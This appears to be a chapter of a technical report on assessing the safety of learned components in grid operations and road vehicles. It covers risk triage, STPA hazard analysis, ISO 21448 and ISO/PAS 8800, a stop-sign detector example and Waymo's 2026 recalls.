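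4. They write down what the system will and will not do, and decide whether to build it, buy it or work with a partner.
5. They choose controls, such as manual overrides, monitoring and security requirements for vendors.

An organisation may stop partway through step 3, after the questions about risk management. By then the team should know the consequence level, how the system could fail and what safeguards it would need. It can stop if that was all it wanted to learn, or continue to detailed planning. If it has found serious gaps, such as no one being able to explain what would happen if the system failed, it should fix them or reconsider the use. Jones and colleagues say a team can reach this point in a single session. Stopping there does not clear the system for use, because the team has not yet planned its deployment or settled on controls.

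The catalogue rates forecasting as Moderate because errors mainly cost money and staff have hours or days to correct them. That seems slightly low for a forecaster that helps set the reserve, as MISO's does, because Stewart and colleagues themselves list reserve failures among the results of a bad forecast. The catalogue rates autonomous grid control as Highest because no one can check a decision before the system carries it out.

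The same kind of calculation can also appear at two levels. A switching sequence is a list of switches to open and close, in order, to reroute power or make a line safe to work on. The catalogue rates switching sequences Low in work-order planning but High in outage management, because an error there could damage equipment or endanger staff. The algorithm alone does not determine the consequence, so the assessor has to rate the use.

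For uses that score medium or high, a longer set of forms covers the limits of the system's authority, its failure modes and its security. According to the main text, the failure scenarios are rated for likelihood, but the forms have no space for these ratings. They cover how a failure could occur, what it would do and how staff would notice. That is enough for triage, but a team that wants to compare the risk with a limit will have to estimate the likelihoods itself.

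The evidence that the workbook helps is limited. Jones and colleagues follow one anonymous utility that wanted to use AI to plan outages at its power plants. In step 3, the utility found that its data were scattered across several systems and that its contracts did not authorise the ChatGPT-based approach it had planned. It dealt with both problems before writing any code. The case is a good reason to check readiness early, but it doesn't test whether the consequence ratings are right.

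### What EPRI has published and what it plans

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, announced a project in August 2026 to build a shared framework for these decisions. EPRI's *SAFERai.power*, the project's web page, sets out three main products:

- a risk framework that sorts uses into tiers and describes failure scenarios, levels of autonomy and guardrails
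- evidence packages, with templates for documenting a system's purpose, data, limitations, test results and monitoring
- an open-source assessment tool whose questions change with the consequence, the level of autonomy and whether the system can write to other systems

EPRI distinguishes advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use, and intends to require stronger safeguards as systems gain more power to act. It also plans to collect separate evidence from a product's vendor and the utility that installs it, because a sound product can still be unsafe in a particular control room. For example, a vendor could show that a switching tool calculates correct sequences, but only the utility can show that its network map is up to date.

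So far EPRI has published only an outline and a schedule. It has not published the tier criteria, the templates or the tool, so a utility cannot yet use the framework to rank anything. EPRI plans to write the classification method in the first six months, run pilots in the next six, and publish version 1.0 between months 13 and 18. The full toolkit is due in 2028.

The project has broad support. The trade publication T&D World reports more than 25 founding members, including MISO, PJM and NERC. Microsoft and NVIDIA are also members, and both have a commercial interest in how strict the tiers will be. EPRI charges members $15,000 to $40,000 a year, depending on their size, and says that paying more does not buy more influence.

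### Five uses ranked

The table below triages five uses, ranking consequence on the workbook's four levels. Stewart and colleagues treat customer energy reports as low-consequence and autonomous protection as high-consequence. Neither Idaho document covers vehicles, but the severity and controllability ratings in ISO 26262 cover much the same two factors as consequence and autonomy. The standard also rates exposure, a form of likelihood that can wait until after triage.

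| Use | Worst credible outcome | Freedom to act | Rank | Depth of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer energy report | A household receives bad advice or another household's data | Sends reports without review | Low | A one-page record of the data, the recipients and the worst outcome, plus a privacy check |
| Net-load forecaster | The operator disconnects several hundred thousand homes for an evening | Advises staff, who have hours to review | Moderate, or High if its output sets the reserve directly | Tests on the most difficult past days, a plan for missing or late forecasts, and a minimum reserve that does not depend on the model |
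| Switching recommendation | A line is live when a repair crew touches it | Advises staff, who may have only minutes | High | A hazard analysis that includes operators and crews, a rule-based check of every step, and a trial alongside the existing procedure |
| Autonomous protection | Healthy lines disconnect and a blackout spreads | Acts in milliseconds | Highest | The analysis for High, plus extensive simulation, independent review and proof that a conventional backup works |
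| Object detector | The car hits a pedestrian at speed | Triggers braking in a fraction of a second | Highest | A hazard analysis of the whole braking system, track tests across the stated driving conditions, and independent review |

Autonomy matters much more when the consequences are serious. The energy report goes out without review and still ranks Low. The switching tool only makes recommendations, but a mistake can kill someone within minutes, so it ranks above a forecaster whose errors could affect far more people.

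### Low-ranked tools that feed serious decisions

A tool's rating can be misleading if another system uses its output. The Cognito catalogue rates asset health monitoring as Low because engineers review its results and routine inspections continue anyway. It rates wildfire prediction as High and lists equipment condition as one of the inputs. If the monitoring tool gives a worn clamp a good score, the wildfire model may underestimate the danger on that line. The engineers who review maintenance plans might never see the error, because the score can reach the wildfire model without passing through their review.

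To prevent this, the assessor can list every person and program that receives a tool's output, then rank the tool by the most serious decision its output can change, unless a check would catch an error before it affected that decision. The assessor has to update the list whenever someone connects a new recipient. Circumstances can also make an error more serious. Stewart and colleagues would automate outage texts, but they warn about automating public messages during an outage, when false information could cause panic.

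Many of the catalogue's lower ratings assume that people will review the output carefully. The workbook lists over-reliance on AI as a risk, and a reviewer who approves everything provides no protection. An assessor can test how well staff review the output by slipping some wrong recommendations into a training session and counting how many they catch. If staff miss most of them, the assessor should rank the tool as though it operated without human review.

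### Scores that depend on the scorer

Jones and colleagues ask the team to score nine kinds of consequence from 0 to 5 and add up the scores. A total of 0 to 15 is low risk, 16 to 30 is medium and 31 to 45 is high. The team must do the longer risk analysis only if the total is medium or high.

Adding the scores can hide a fatal hazard. Suppose a wrong switching recommendation could kill one member of a repair crew without causing an outage. The team might give safety a 5, reputation a 4 and cost a 3, with zeros elsewhere. The total is 12, so the tool counts as low risk and the team can skip the full analysis. Even a tool with the maximum score in three categories could total only 15. To avoid missing such hazards, any safety score of 4 or 5 should trigger the full analysis, whatever the total.

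The total also depends on who does the scoring. If one team scores every category one point higher than another team does, its total is nine points higher, which is enough to move a tool from 11 (low) to 20 (medium). The workbook describes a 3 as a "noticeable impact requiring significant response", and reasonable people could disagree about what that means. In Stewart and colleagues' outage scale, the top score can represent anything from an outage at a single home to one across the whole territory, depending on who is assessing. An outage affecting 5,000 customers could therefore get the worst possible score at a small cooperative and be a minor event for a large utility, even though the customers suffer equally.

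Numbers make such disagreements easier to spot. For instance, a team could define a service-loss score of 3 as 10,000 homes without power for an hour. An operator, a safety engineer and someone from customer service could also score the tool separately and then compare their reasons. If they cannot agree, the higher score is safer, because too much analysis usually does less harm than too little.

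### The cost of not deploying

Stewart and colleagues also rate the consequences of not using AI, because a utility that rejects a learned component still has to do the job some other way. They argue that manual work can become a bottleneck in an emergency, that overworked operators misread complex situations, and that slow analysis delays the response. They rate these consequences as high for fault detection, moderate for outage management and autonomous grid control, and low for predictive maintenance.

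The comparison favours waiting on autonomous control, because errors there fall in the highest consequence class, while doing without it has only moderate consequences. The choice is harder for fault location. A faulty tool could delay repairs, but crews with no tool may take longer to find a dangerous fallen line. A utility could start with a tool that suggests a location while crews keep using their existing methods.

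These ratings are rougher than those for deployment. Stewart and colleagues rate the lack of predictive maintenance as low, although their description mentions "catastrophic failures". They give no outage records to support the ratings. They also mostly compare AI with manual work, although utilities already have conventional automation for some of these jobs. In the Cognito workbook, the question is optional and unscored, so a team can complete the forms by scoring only the harm that AI might cause.

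The same omission would distort a decision about the object detector. Suppose that, over a billion kilometres, cars without automatic braking seriously injure 10 pedestrians. With the detector, they seriously injure 6 pedestrians, but false braking also seriously injures 1 person in a car behind. The detector therefore prevents 3 serious injuries overall. An assessor who counted only the injury from false braking would conclude that the cars were safer without the detector.

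## Finding hazards in the control loop

A use that ranks High or Highest in triage needs a hazard analysis that can find danger even when every part works. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for this purpose. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a control problem. In this view, an accident happens when the people and machines controlling a system fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not a part has failed.

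One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that had to shut down its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground. Sensors on its legs were there to detect touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these false signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them. The software also started running early, to spread the load on the processor. It registered the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. An engineer checking each part for faults could have found none.

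Thomas (2024) describes such accidents in terms of a control loop. A controller sends control actions to a process and gets feedback from it. The feedback shapes the controller's process model, which is its estimate of the process's state, and the controller chooses its next action based on that model. The lander's software had the wrong process model, so it took an action that would have been correct on the ground. A dispatcher in a grid control room is also a controller, whose process model is what he or she believes about the grid.

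STPA has four steps. The analyst defines losses and hazards, draws the control structure, lists unsafe control actions, and works out the loss scenarios that could lead to them.

### Losses and hazards

A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. Three losses are enough for the net-load forecaster:

- L1: someone is injured or dies
- L2: customers lose power
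- L3: grid equipment is damaged

The analyst then lists the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. In H1, the grid enters an hour with too little reserve to cover the actual net load, which could cause L1 and L2. In H2, a line carries more power than its limit, which could cause all three losses.

Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component in a hazard. "The forecaster underestimates net load", for example, is a cause of H1, and an analyst who started from it would overlook the ways a grid can run short despite a good forecast. They also advise against the word "unsafe", which only restates the problem, and suggest merging hazards if there are more than seven to ten.

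The analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint. For H1, the grid must enter every hour with enough reserve to cover the actual net load. The analyst also writes a constraint in case the hazard still occurs. If reserve runs short, staff must find out and restore it before they have to disconnect customers. Neither constraint specifies a solution, because it is too early to choose one.

### The control structure

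The control structure is a diagram of who controls what. Analysts usually draw it with boxes and arrows, but a table can hold the same information:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | Generators | Start, stop, raise or lower output | Current output, time needed to start |
| Dispatcher | Supply to customers | Disconnect, reconnect | Demand, grid frequency |
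| Plant staff | One generating unit | Adjust fuel and steam | Temperature, pressure, speed |
| Forecasting team | The forecaster | Retrain, correct inputs, switch off | Record of past errors |

The forecaster only informs the dispatcher, so it is not in the first column. If its output changed the reserve without anyone's approval, it would become a controller and need its own row. MISO's scheme comes close to this, since a high label from the model raises the short-term reserve.

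An empty cell already counts as a finding. For example, if no one sends the forecasting team the record of past errors, the team cannot know when to retrain the model.

### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command, or the lack of one, that creates a hazard in a given context. The analyst checks each control action against four standard types, shown here for the dispatcher's order to start a plant:

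| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The dispatcher does not order another plant to start when the evening's net load will exceed the forecast by more than the reserve | H1 |
| Provided | The dispatcher starts a plant whose only line to the city is already full | H2 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The dispatcher gives the order at 17:15 for an 18:00 peak, and the plant needs 90 minutes | H1 |
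| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The dispatcher shuts the plant down at 18:30 while net load is still rising | H1 |

A complete entry includes the actor, the type of error, the action, the context, and the resulting hazard. The context is essential because on most evenings the dispatcher can safely leave the extra plant off.

### One loss scenario and one requirement

A loss scenario explains how the hazard could happen. Some scenarios explain why a controller gives a bad command or no command. Others begin with a correct command that has no effect, as when the dispatcher orders a plant to start in time but the plant has no gas.

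Take the first row of the table. On a hot day, the forecaster predicts a net load of 70 GW at 18:00, including 5 GW of solar output, and the dispatcher holds 3 GW of reserve. Smoke from a distant wildfire drifts over the solar farms. At 16:00, solar output is 3 GW below forecast. But the smoke has also cooled the afternoon, so air conditioners are using less power and demand is 2.5 GW below forecast. With wind as expected, the net-load error is:

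−2.5 − (−3) = 0.5 GW

The dispatcher's screen shows only this total, so the dispatcher concludes that the forecast is holding and starts no spare plants. By 18:00 the saving in demand has ended. Demand is now 1 GW above forecast and solar output is still 3 GW below, so the error is 1 − (−3) = 4 GW, and the grid is 1 GW short. The spare plants take 90 minutes to start, so the dispatcher would have had to order them by 16:30.

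The forecaster's trouble with smoke is an insufficiency, but it caused a shortage only because the screen combined two large errors that happened to cancel out. That suggests a safety requirement:

*When the demand, wind or solar error exceeds 2 GW, the control-room software must alert the dispatcher within five minutes, even if the errors cancel out.*

In the scenario, the alert would arrive by 16:05, leaving 25 minutes to order power from a plant. Engineers can test the requirement by replaying old data. They don't have to specify how the forecaster should handle smoke, and the alert would also work if dust or snow covered the panels.

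The alert could create a new hazard. If one of the errors passes 2 GW every other day, dispatchers will start to ignore the alert. The analyst should count how often an error passed 2 GW last year, then add the alert to the control structure and repeat the last two steps.

### The detector and the braking planner

In the vehicle, the braking planner is the controller, and the object detector supplies its feedback. The planner's main control action is the brake command, which can be unsafe in all four ways. The planner might not brake for a pedestrian, might brake for a shadow with a lorry close behind, might brake half a second late, or might release the brakes while the pedestrian is still in the way.

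An early release of the brakes is easy to overlook because the detector has already found the pedestrian. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h and starts braking at 7 m/s² when the pedestrian is 20 metres away. After one second, it has slowed to 25 km/h and the pedestrian is 9.6 metres away. Hard braking tips the nose of the car down, which moves the pedestrian towards the top of the camera image. If few training images show people there, the confidence score could fall below the threshold, and the planner would release the brakes. If the detector finds the pedestrian again a second later, the car will have rolled another 6.9 metres. It will then have 2.7 metres to stop but need 3.4, so it will hit the pedestrian at about 11 km/h.

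A tester who ran the detector on images recorded at a steady speed would not discover this, because the planner's own command changes what the camera sees. The requirement applies to the planner:

*Once the planner has begun to brake for a pedestrian, it must keep braking until the car has stopped or the sensors show that the path is clear. The loss of a detection does not count as a clear path.*

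Engineers can meet this requirement with ordinary code, without retraining the detector. But a car that brakes for a shadow may now come to a complete stop.

### Driving systems trained end to end

This analysis works because the detector and the planner are separate. An ordinary STPA would show a system trained end to end as a single box, so the analyst could write that the box might not brake but could say little about why.

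*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends STPA to such systems in two ways. It diagrams the parts inside the model, and it applies the four types of unsafe control action to development as well as driving. Its control structure covers information gathering, data preparation, training, verification and deployment. It treats developers as controllers and their choice of training scenes as a control action.

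The extension covers only modular end-to-end systems, which still have separate parts for perception, navigation and planning but train them together. A monolithic system is a single network, so it has no such parts to draw. The development stages would still apply to it, because someone has to choose the data and approve the test results.

The case study is a highway driving function that can steer and brake by itself but must hand control to the driver when it reaches its limits. Kou and colleagues list 14 representative unsafe control actions, and 11 of them occur before deployment. For example, developers leave out scenes of cars weaving at motorway ramps, or they reward the model for efficient cruising at the expense of safe merging. During verification, the evaluator scores emergency manoeuvres too generously.

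For six of the 14, the paper also gives causes and requirements. One of the six is a failure to ask the driver to take over when the car leaves its operational design domain. The possible causes are a monitor that reacts poorly to sudden changes, a slow link between the monitor and the driver's display, a badly set threshold, and a prompt that is too easy to miss at high speed. The list is useful because an engineer who looked only at the monitor would miss the other three causes.

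Kou and colleagues say that conventional methods would have missed most of the problems they found, but they did not test this by having another team apply ordinary STPA or FMEA to the same function. The ML FMEA also goes through development step by step, so it might well catch the missing ramp scenes. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA can begin at the concept stage and that development processes help control safety.

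The results are also less specific than a good STPA should be. One listed unsafe control action, "insufficient detection of small obstacles", describes poor performance without identifying a command or a context. The published requirements contain no numbers. To check a design against the requirement for a "low-latency" link, a tester would need to know how many milliseconds are acceptable.

### Workload and language models

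STPA can produce a lot of paperwork. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with 5 components and 20 control actions. Four types of error for each action make 80 unsafe control actions, and four types of scenario for each of those make 320 loss scenarios. At 15 minutes per scenario, one engineer would need two working weeks just to write them down.

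The total in this calculation grows in proportion to the number of control actions, at 16 scenarios each, not exponentially as the paper warns. It is also an upper limit, since many combinations make no sense or repeat each other. In an analysis of a collision avoidance system by Sulaman and colleagues, 14 commands could have given 56 unsafe control actions, but the analyst ended up with 22 distinct hazards.

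Raeisdanaei and colleagues offer a free software library that stores losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and scenarios as linked records, so an engineer can trace a requirement back to the loss it is meant to prevent. They also use a language model to draft the unsafe control actions and scenarios after an engineer has defined the losses and hazards and drawn the control structure. The engineer then rejects the bad entries and adds more.

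In a test using GPT-4o on the *STPA Handbook*'s example of an aircraft braking system, reviewers familiar with STPA judged 39 of 50 unsafe control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 incorrect. They judged 49 of 50 loss scenarios correct and useful.

The result for loss scenarios is much too favorable. The prompt included hazards from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those. In one, a satellite communication error prevents the collection of scientific data, which has nothing to do with an aircraft's brakes. Without these, only 27 useful scenarios remain, and some of those have little content, such as one in which a structural failure of the wing damages the airframe.

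Earlier studies cited in the paper found that about half or fewer of a model's outputs were correct. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might do much better. But the test would still not measure how many real hazards the model failed to list. An assessor most needs to know this number, because an engineer can delete a bad scenario in seconds but may never notice a missing one. The handbook's example is also public, so the answers may have been in the model's training data.

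In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used a language model to help analyze the hazards of an everyday product, an app that recommends hiking trails. The model helped list 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards for less than $2. With human supervision, it then merged the hazards into 50. Some were useful to identify, such as the app recommending a trail in dangerous conditions. The analysis also showed that a planned monitoring dashboard would be useless unless someone was assigned to check it.

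This is a position paper with one example, and it does not measure accuracy. The example still shows that listing possible hazards now takes almost no effort, and that most of the work lies in deciding which ones are real and which matter. Hong and colleagues pursued three of their 50, but a team analysing a vehicle would have to justify setting aside the other 47.

### STPA beside older methods

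Sun, Li and Zio (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, compared four methods on the same automatic emergency braking system. HAZOP (hazard and operability study) looks for ways a system could deviate from its design. FRAM (functional resonance analysis method) examines how ordinary variations in several functions can combine into a large effect. They evaluated the methods with a model of technology acceptance, which concerns whether people would find a tool useful and adopt it. They also discussed the advantages of each method and how to combine them. This kind of evaluation can help a team choose a method its staff will use, but it does not measure how many hazards each method finds or misses.

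Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, give counts for a system that uses radar and a camera to warn the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher analysed the system with STPA, and a second then applied FMEA without seeing the STPA results.

STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. According to the paper, 13 were common to both, which leaves 9 found only by STPA and 8 found only by FMEA. But the paper's matching table lists 11 STPA hazards with no FMEA equivalent. The totals differ because two STPA hazards each match two FMEA entries.

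The differences matter for a learned detector because FMEA missed the hazard of the object detection system giving incorrect information, as opposed to none. It also missed three forms of unnecessary braking. Of the eight hazards that only FMEA found, six involved component failures. STPA also gave more detailed causes, including delayed messages between parts, while FMEA gave each hazard a priority.

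Neither method found any hazard involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system has little human input, which is hard to accept because its first safeguard is a warning to the driver. A missing warning is also rated negligible in the STPA results because the car would still brake by itself. But the listed causes include incorrect information about the vehicle or the object ahead, which could also prevent the automatic braking.

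Because one person applied each method, the study cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. Still, STPA missed eight hazards in this study, which contradicts Leveson and Thomas's claim that in every comparison it found everything the older methods found, and more. The researchers conclude that the two methods complement each other.

*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* is more favourable to STPA. It compares STPA with functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when a function is lost or goes wrong. It concludes that STPA is the better choice for systems made of several interacting, software-heavy parts.

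Sources disagree about the cost of STPA. Leveson and Thomas say it takes much less time and money than traditional methods. Kou and colleagues rate its cost as high and that of FMEA and fault trees as low, though they give no measurements. Sulaman's earlier analysis, *Hazard Analysis Using STPA* (2014), rates the effort as moderate. For a learned component, a team should budget for STPA as additional work, since the hardware will still need FMEA.

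### Probabilities, analysts and accident records

STPA's developers deliberately left out probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that a failure probability makes sense only for events that follow a statistical pattern, which software and people don't. That is too strong for a learned component, because Pai's formula gives a failure probability for a stated mix of inputs. An organisation also needs a rough likelihood to compare a risk with its limit, or to decide which of 80 unsafe control actions to address first. STPA links each action to a loss, so a team can rank them by severity alone. A 2023 report by VTT, Finland's technical research centre, covers prioritisation as an extension to STPA's four steps.

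Once STPA has found the scenario, the team can estimate its likelihood separately. If smoke covers the solar farms on six evenings a year, and on a third of those evenings the errors cancel out until it is too late, the grid runs short about twice a year. The analyst can add this shortage to a fault tree as its own event.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. The four types prompt the analyst to ask what happens if the car releases its brakes too soon, but someone who doesn't know that a braking car dips at the front will not think of the scenario above. STPA has no list of such triggering conditions. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers spot gaps. That should make omissions easier to see, but only within the control structure the analyst has drawn.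 If the diagram leaves out the link between braking and the camera's view, the scenarios will leave it out too, even if they cover everything in the diagram.

FMEA has the same weakness. Sulaman and colleagues note that two analysts who start from the same information are likely to reach different results with any method. One remedy is for two people to draw the control structure independently and compare diagrams before continuing the analysis. For the forecaster, one of them should be a dispatcher, who will know what the screen shows at 16:00.

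The lack of proof that STPA reduces accidents is harder to remedy. Sulaman and colleagues compared lists of hazards, and a longer list does not necessarily make a car safer. Leveson and Thomas come closest to testing outcomes. They report that in some comparisons the system had already had an accident unknown to the analysts, and only STPA found the cause. This is good evidence that the method can find real causes, though it comes from the people who promote it. It doesn't show that a company would have acted on the finding in time. Serious accidents are also so rare that comparing accident rates with and without STPA would take many years and a very large number of systems.

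A grid operator can run a smaller test on its own records. It would give the analysts the forecaster's design as it stood two years ago, without telling them which days the reserve ran short or why. It could then count the days on which the analysts' scenarios would have explained the shortfall.

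## Finding the conditions a learned component cannot handle

STPA relies on the analyst to think of triggering conditions. Vehicle engineers search for them under ISO 21448, the international standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The standard covers functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep in a car that needs supervision.

### The four areas of ISO 21448

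Developers who follow the standard sort each driving scenario into one of four areas, based on whether the vehicle behaves hazardously in that scenario and whether the developers know about it. The four areas are shown here with examples for the object detector.

| | Harmless | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in daylight, and the car has stopped in every test | Area 2: a person crouches by a van, and tests have shown that the detector gives a low score |
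| Unknown | Area 4: a cyclist tows a kayak, which no one has considered, but the car would cope | Area 3: hard braking tips the car's nose down and the detector loses the pedestrian, which no one has considered |

No one can fill in the bottom row except in hindsight, because a scenario stops being unknown once someone writes it down. The standard requires the developer to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk meets acceptance criteria set beforehand.

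Engineers deal with known hazardous scenarios mostly through analysis and redesign. They list the weaknesses of each sensor and algorithm, then look through the operational design domain for conditions that could expose those weaknesses, such as low sun that blinds a camera. After making a change, such as adding a radar, they test the same scenarios again. If the car now behaves safely, they reclassify the scenarios as known and harmless. Excluding a condition such as snow from the operational design domain helps only if the car can detect that condition.

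Developers cannot write tests for scenarios they do not know about, so they search for them by driving long distances on public roads, combining conditions at random in simulation, and studying accident reports and recordings from cars in service. The list of known hazardous scenarios should grow during testing as they discover more, and a short list may mean that the team has not searched thoroughly.

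### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 only briefly covers the problems raised by training a component on data. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, covers them at length. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and already lists it for revision. It applies to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds and concentrates on machine learning.

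The document adapts ISO 26262 to address malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to address insufficiencies. It also covers some functions outside the scope of ISO 21448, which concerns systems that need to be aware of their surroundings. One example is an engine controller that uses AI to improve its own performance.

The safety lifecycle starts with requirements that engineers have already derived for the vehicle. Developers refine these into requirements on the AI system's outputs, choose a design, gather data, train the component, test it and analyse the remaining errors. They also plan what to measure once the vehicle is on the road. If results are poor at any stage, they return to an earlier one. The document does not cover hazard analysis, so a team still needs a method like STPA to produce the starting requirements.

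Developers must be able to trace every refined requirement to a vehicle-level requirement, a critical scenario, an assumption, or a possible cause of an insufficiency. Datasets have their own lifecycle and safety analysis. For example, if heavy rain is a triggering condition, the team writes a requirement for images of heavy rain and checks that the dataset meets it. When a component meets its requirements for only some inputs, its developers must tell the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who can then add a safeguard or restrict where the car drives.

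The work ends in an assurance argument, a safety case for the AI system. Its top claim might be that the detector adds no unreasonable risk, with narrower claims beneath it about requirements, data and tests, each backed by evidence. According to ISO, uses of AI vary too much and techniques change too fast for detailed requirements on the process or the product. That is a fair reason, but without such requirements there is no common pass mark, so two manufacturers could both follow the document and accept very different miss rates.

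### A stop-sign detector from requirement to test

A month later, BSI, the British standards body, published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). It follows a traffic sign detector through one pass of the lifecycle, using stop signs as the main case.

The starting point is the number of stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins leaves that number open. If it were 1, and the car met 200 stop signs in that distance, it could miss 1 sign in 200. The camera takes many images of each sign, so engineers then work out how many images must contain a detection for the car to respond safely, and at what distance. The result is three requirements:

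- The component must detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of it.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must avoid reporting one, "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The 80 metres allow for comfortable braking, since a car that slows at a gentle 2 m/s² can stop in that distance from 64 km/h. The 95% is less reassuring because, as in Pai's aircraft system, the missed images may all show the same sign. Given 20 signs with equal numbers of images, a detector could meet the requirement by recognising 19 of them every time and the twentieth never. A separate limit on signs that the detector always misses would close this gap.

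The limit on false detections has a similar weakness. On the most natural reading, it allows a false stop sign in up to 1 image in 100. At ten images a second, that could mean one every ten seconds on a road with no stop signs, so the car must never brake based on a single image. In Hawkins's design, the decision software does combine detections from several images.

Developers need a score they can compute on a set of images, and Hawkins uses mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number between 0 and 1, and mAP is its mean across the types of sign. Hawkins requires a score of at least 0.90 for stop signs.

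That score does not guarantee the three vehicle-level requirements. A detector that found 90% of the signs with no false reports would score 0.90, yet it could fail the 95% requirement if the missed signs were within 80 metres. The position requirement is even harder to guarantee with mAP, which counts a detection as correct if the detector's box overlaps the true box by enough, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If the true box is 40 pixels square and the detector draws one of 36 pixels inside it, the overlap is 36² / 40² = 0.81, which is high. But if the car judged distance from the sign's apparent size alone, it would place a sign 80 metres away at 89 metres, an error of 9 metres where the limit is 1.2. Hawkins says developers must justify the 0.90 against all three requirements but does not give the calculation.

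The detector must also keep its score across a list of conditions. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs have three each. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every viable one. The dataset has about 52,000 images covering 43 types of sign, but one image of each type in each combination would take 74,304. Some combinations cannot occur, but even a short list of conditions can quickly require more images than a large dataset contains.

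The images came from German roads, although the car is for British ones. The team removed signs that Britain does not use, but this did not add the British signs that Germany lacks. British signs also usually stand on the left of the road, but the list of conditions does not include a sign's position in the image. There were too few images of heavy rain, so the team added artificial images, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog. Staff checked a random sample of the generated images. This can catch rain that looks wrong to a person, but not rain that looks right yet affects the detector differently from real rain.

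The team held back 20% of each type of sign for internal tests, trained many candidate models, and chose the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. People who had taken no part in development then built a separate verification set, adding extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. The chosen model kept its mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

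A haze level of 0.5 describes how strongly software altered an image. Someone has to convert it into metres of visibility before writing it into an operational design domain, and the car has to be able to measure visibility. Hawkins's stated aim was a detector no worse in fog than a competent driver, but he reports no results for drivers. He suggests that the vehicle team might use such a finding to allow the system to operate only up to a certain level of fog.

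### Flooded roads

In 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, recalled its driving software several times over conditions the software handled badly. The facts below come largely from Waymo's own recall reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo does not say in its flood or construction-zone reports whether a learned component was responsible.

The flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. Waymo restricted operations the same day, using weather controls and changes to its maps. In May, NHTSA instructed the company to describe the final remedy in an amended report (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*,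 2026).

The triggering condition is deep standing water across a lane on a fairly fast road. The filing shows that the car detected the water and did not stop. Waymo left the space for the cause blank, so any explanation is inference. The sensors may have detected the surface but been unable to judge the depth, or the planner may have treated stopping on a fast road as the greater danger. These faults need different remedies, and the filing contains no evidence that favors either explanation.

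A conventional analysis could easily have listed this condition, since floods are familiar. An analyst using ISO 26262 could have included a flooded road among the driving situations, but would then have examined what happens there if something breaks, which was not the problem. An analyst using STPA could have written the unsafe control action in one line: the planner does not stop when the lane ahead is under deep water.

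Waymo had probably listed it too. The company describes its new limits as excluding "additional" operating conditions, which suggests that it already restricted driving in some bad weather. If so, the flood was a known hazardous scenario whose risk Waymo had not reduced enough. The new limits may not have been enough either, since Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

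### Closed freeway lanes

The recall over construction zones covered 3,871 vehicles able to drive on freeways without a driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events and mentions others. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

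At least two conditions triggered the failures: a closed ramp marked by a sign, and a lane closed by a row of cones. The filing establishes that the cars in the Phoenix events did not recognise the signs. For the Bay Area events, Waymo says the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. This does not show which reason applied to which car, and the cause is again left blank. A passenger quoted in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* remembered signs, lights and police as his car sped up during one May incident. His account shows that a person could see the closure, but not whether the car's detector registered it.

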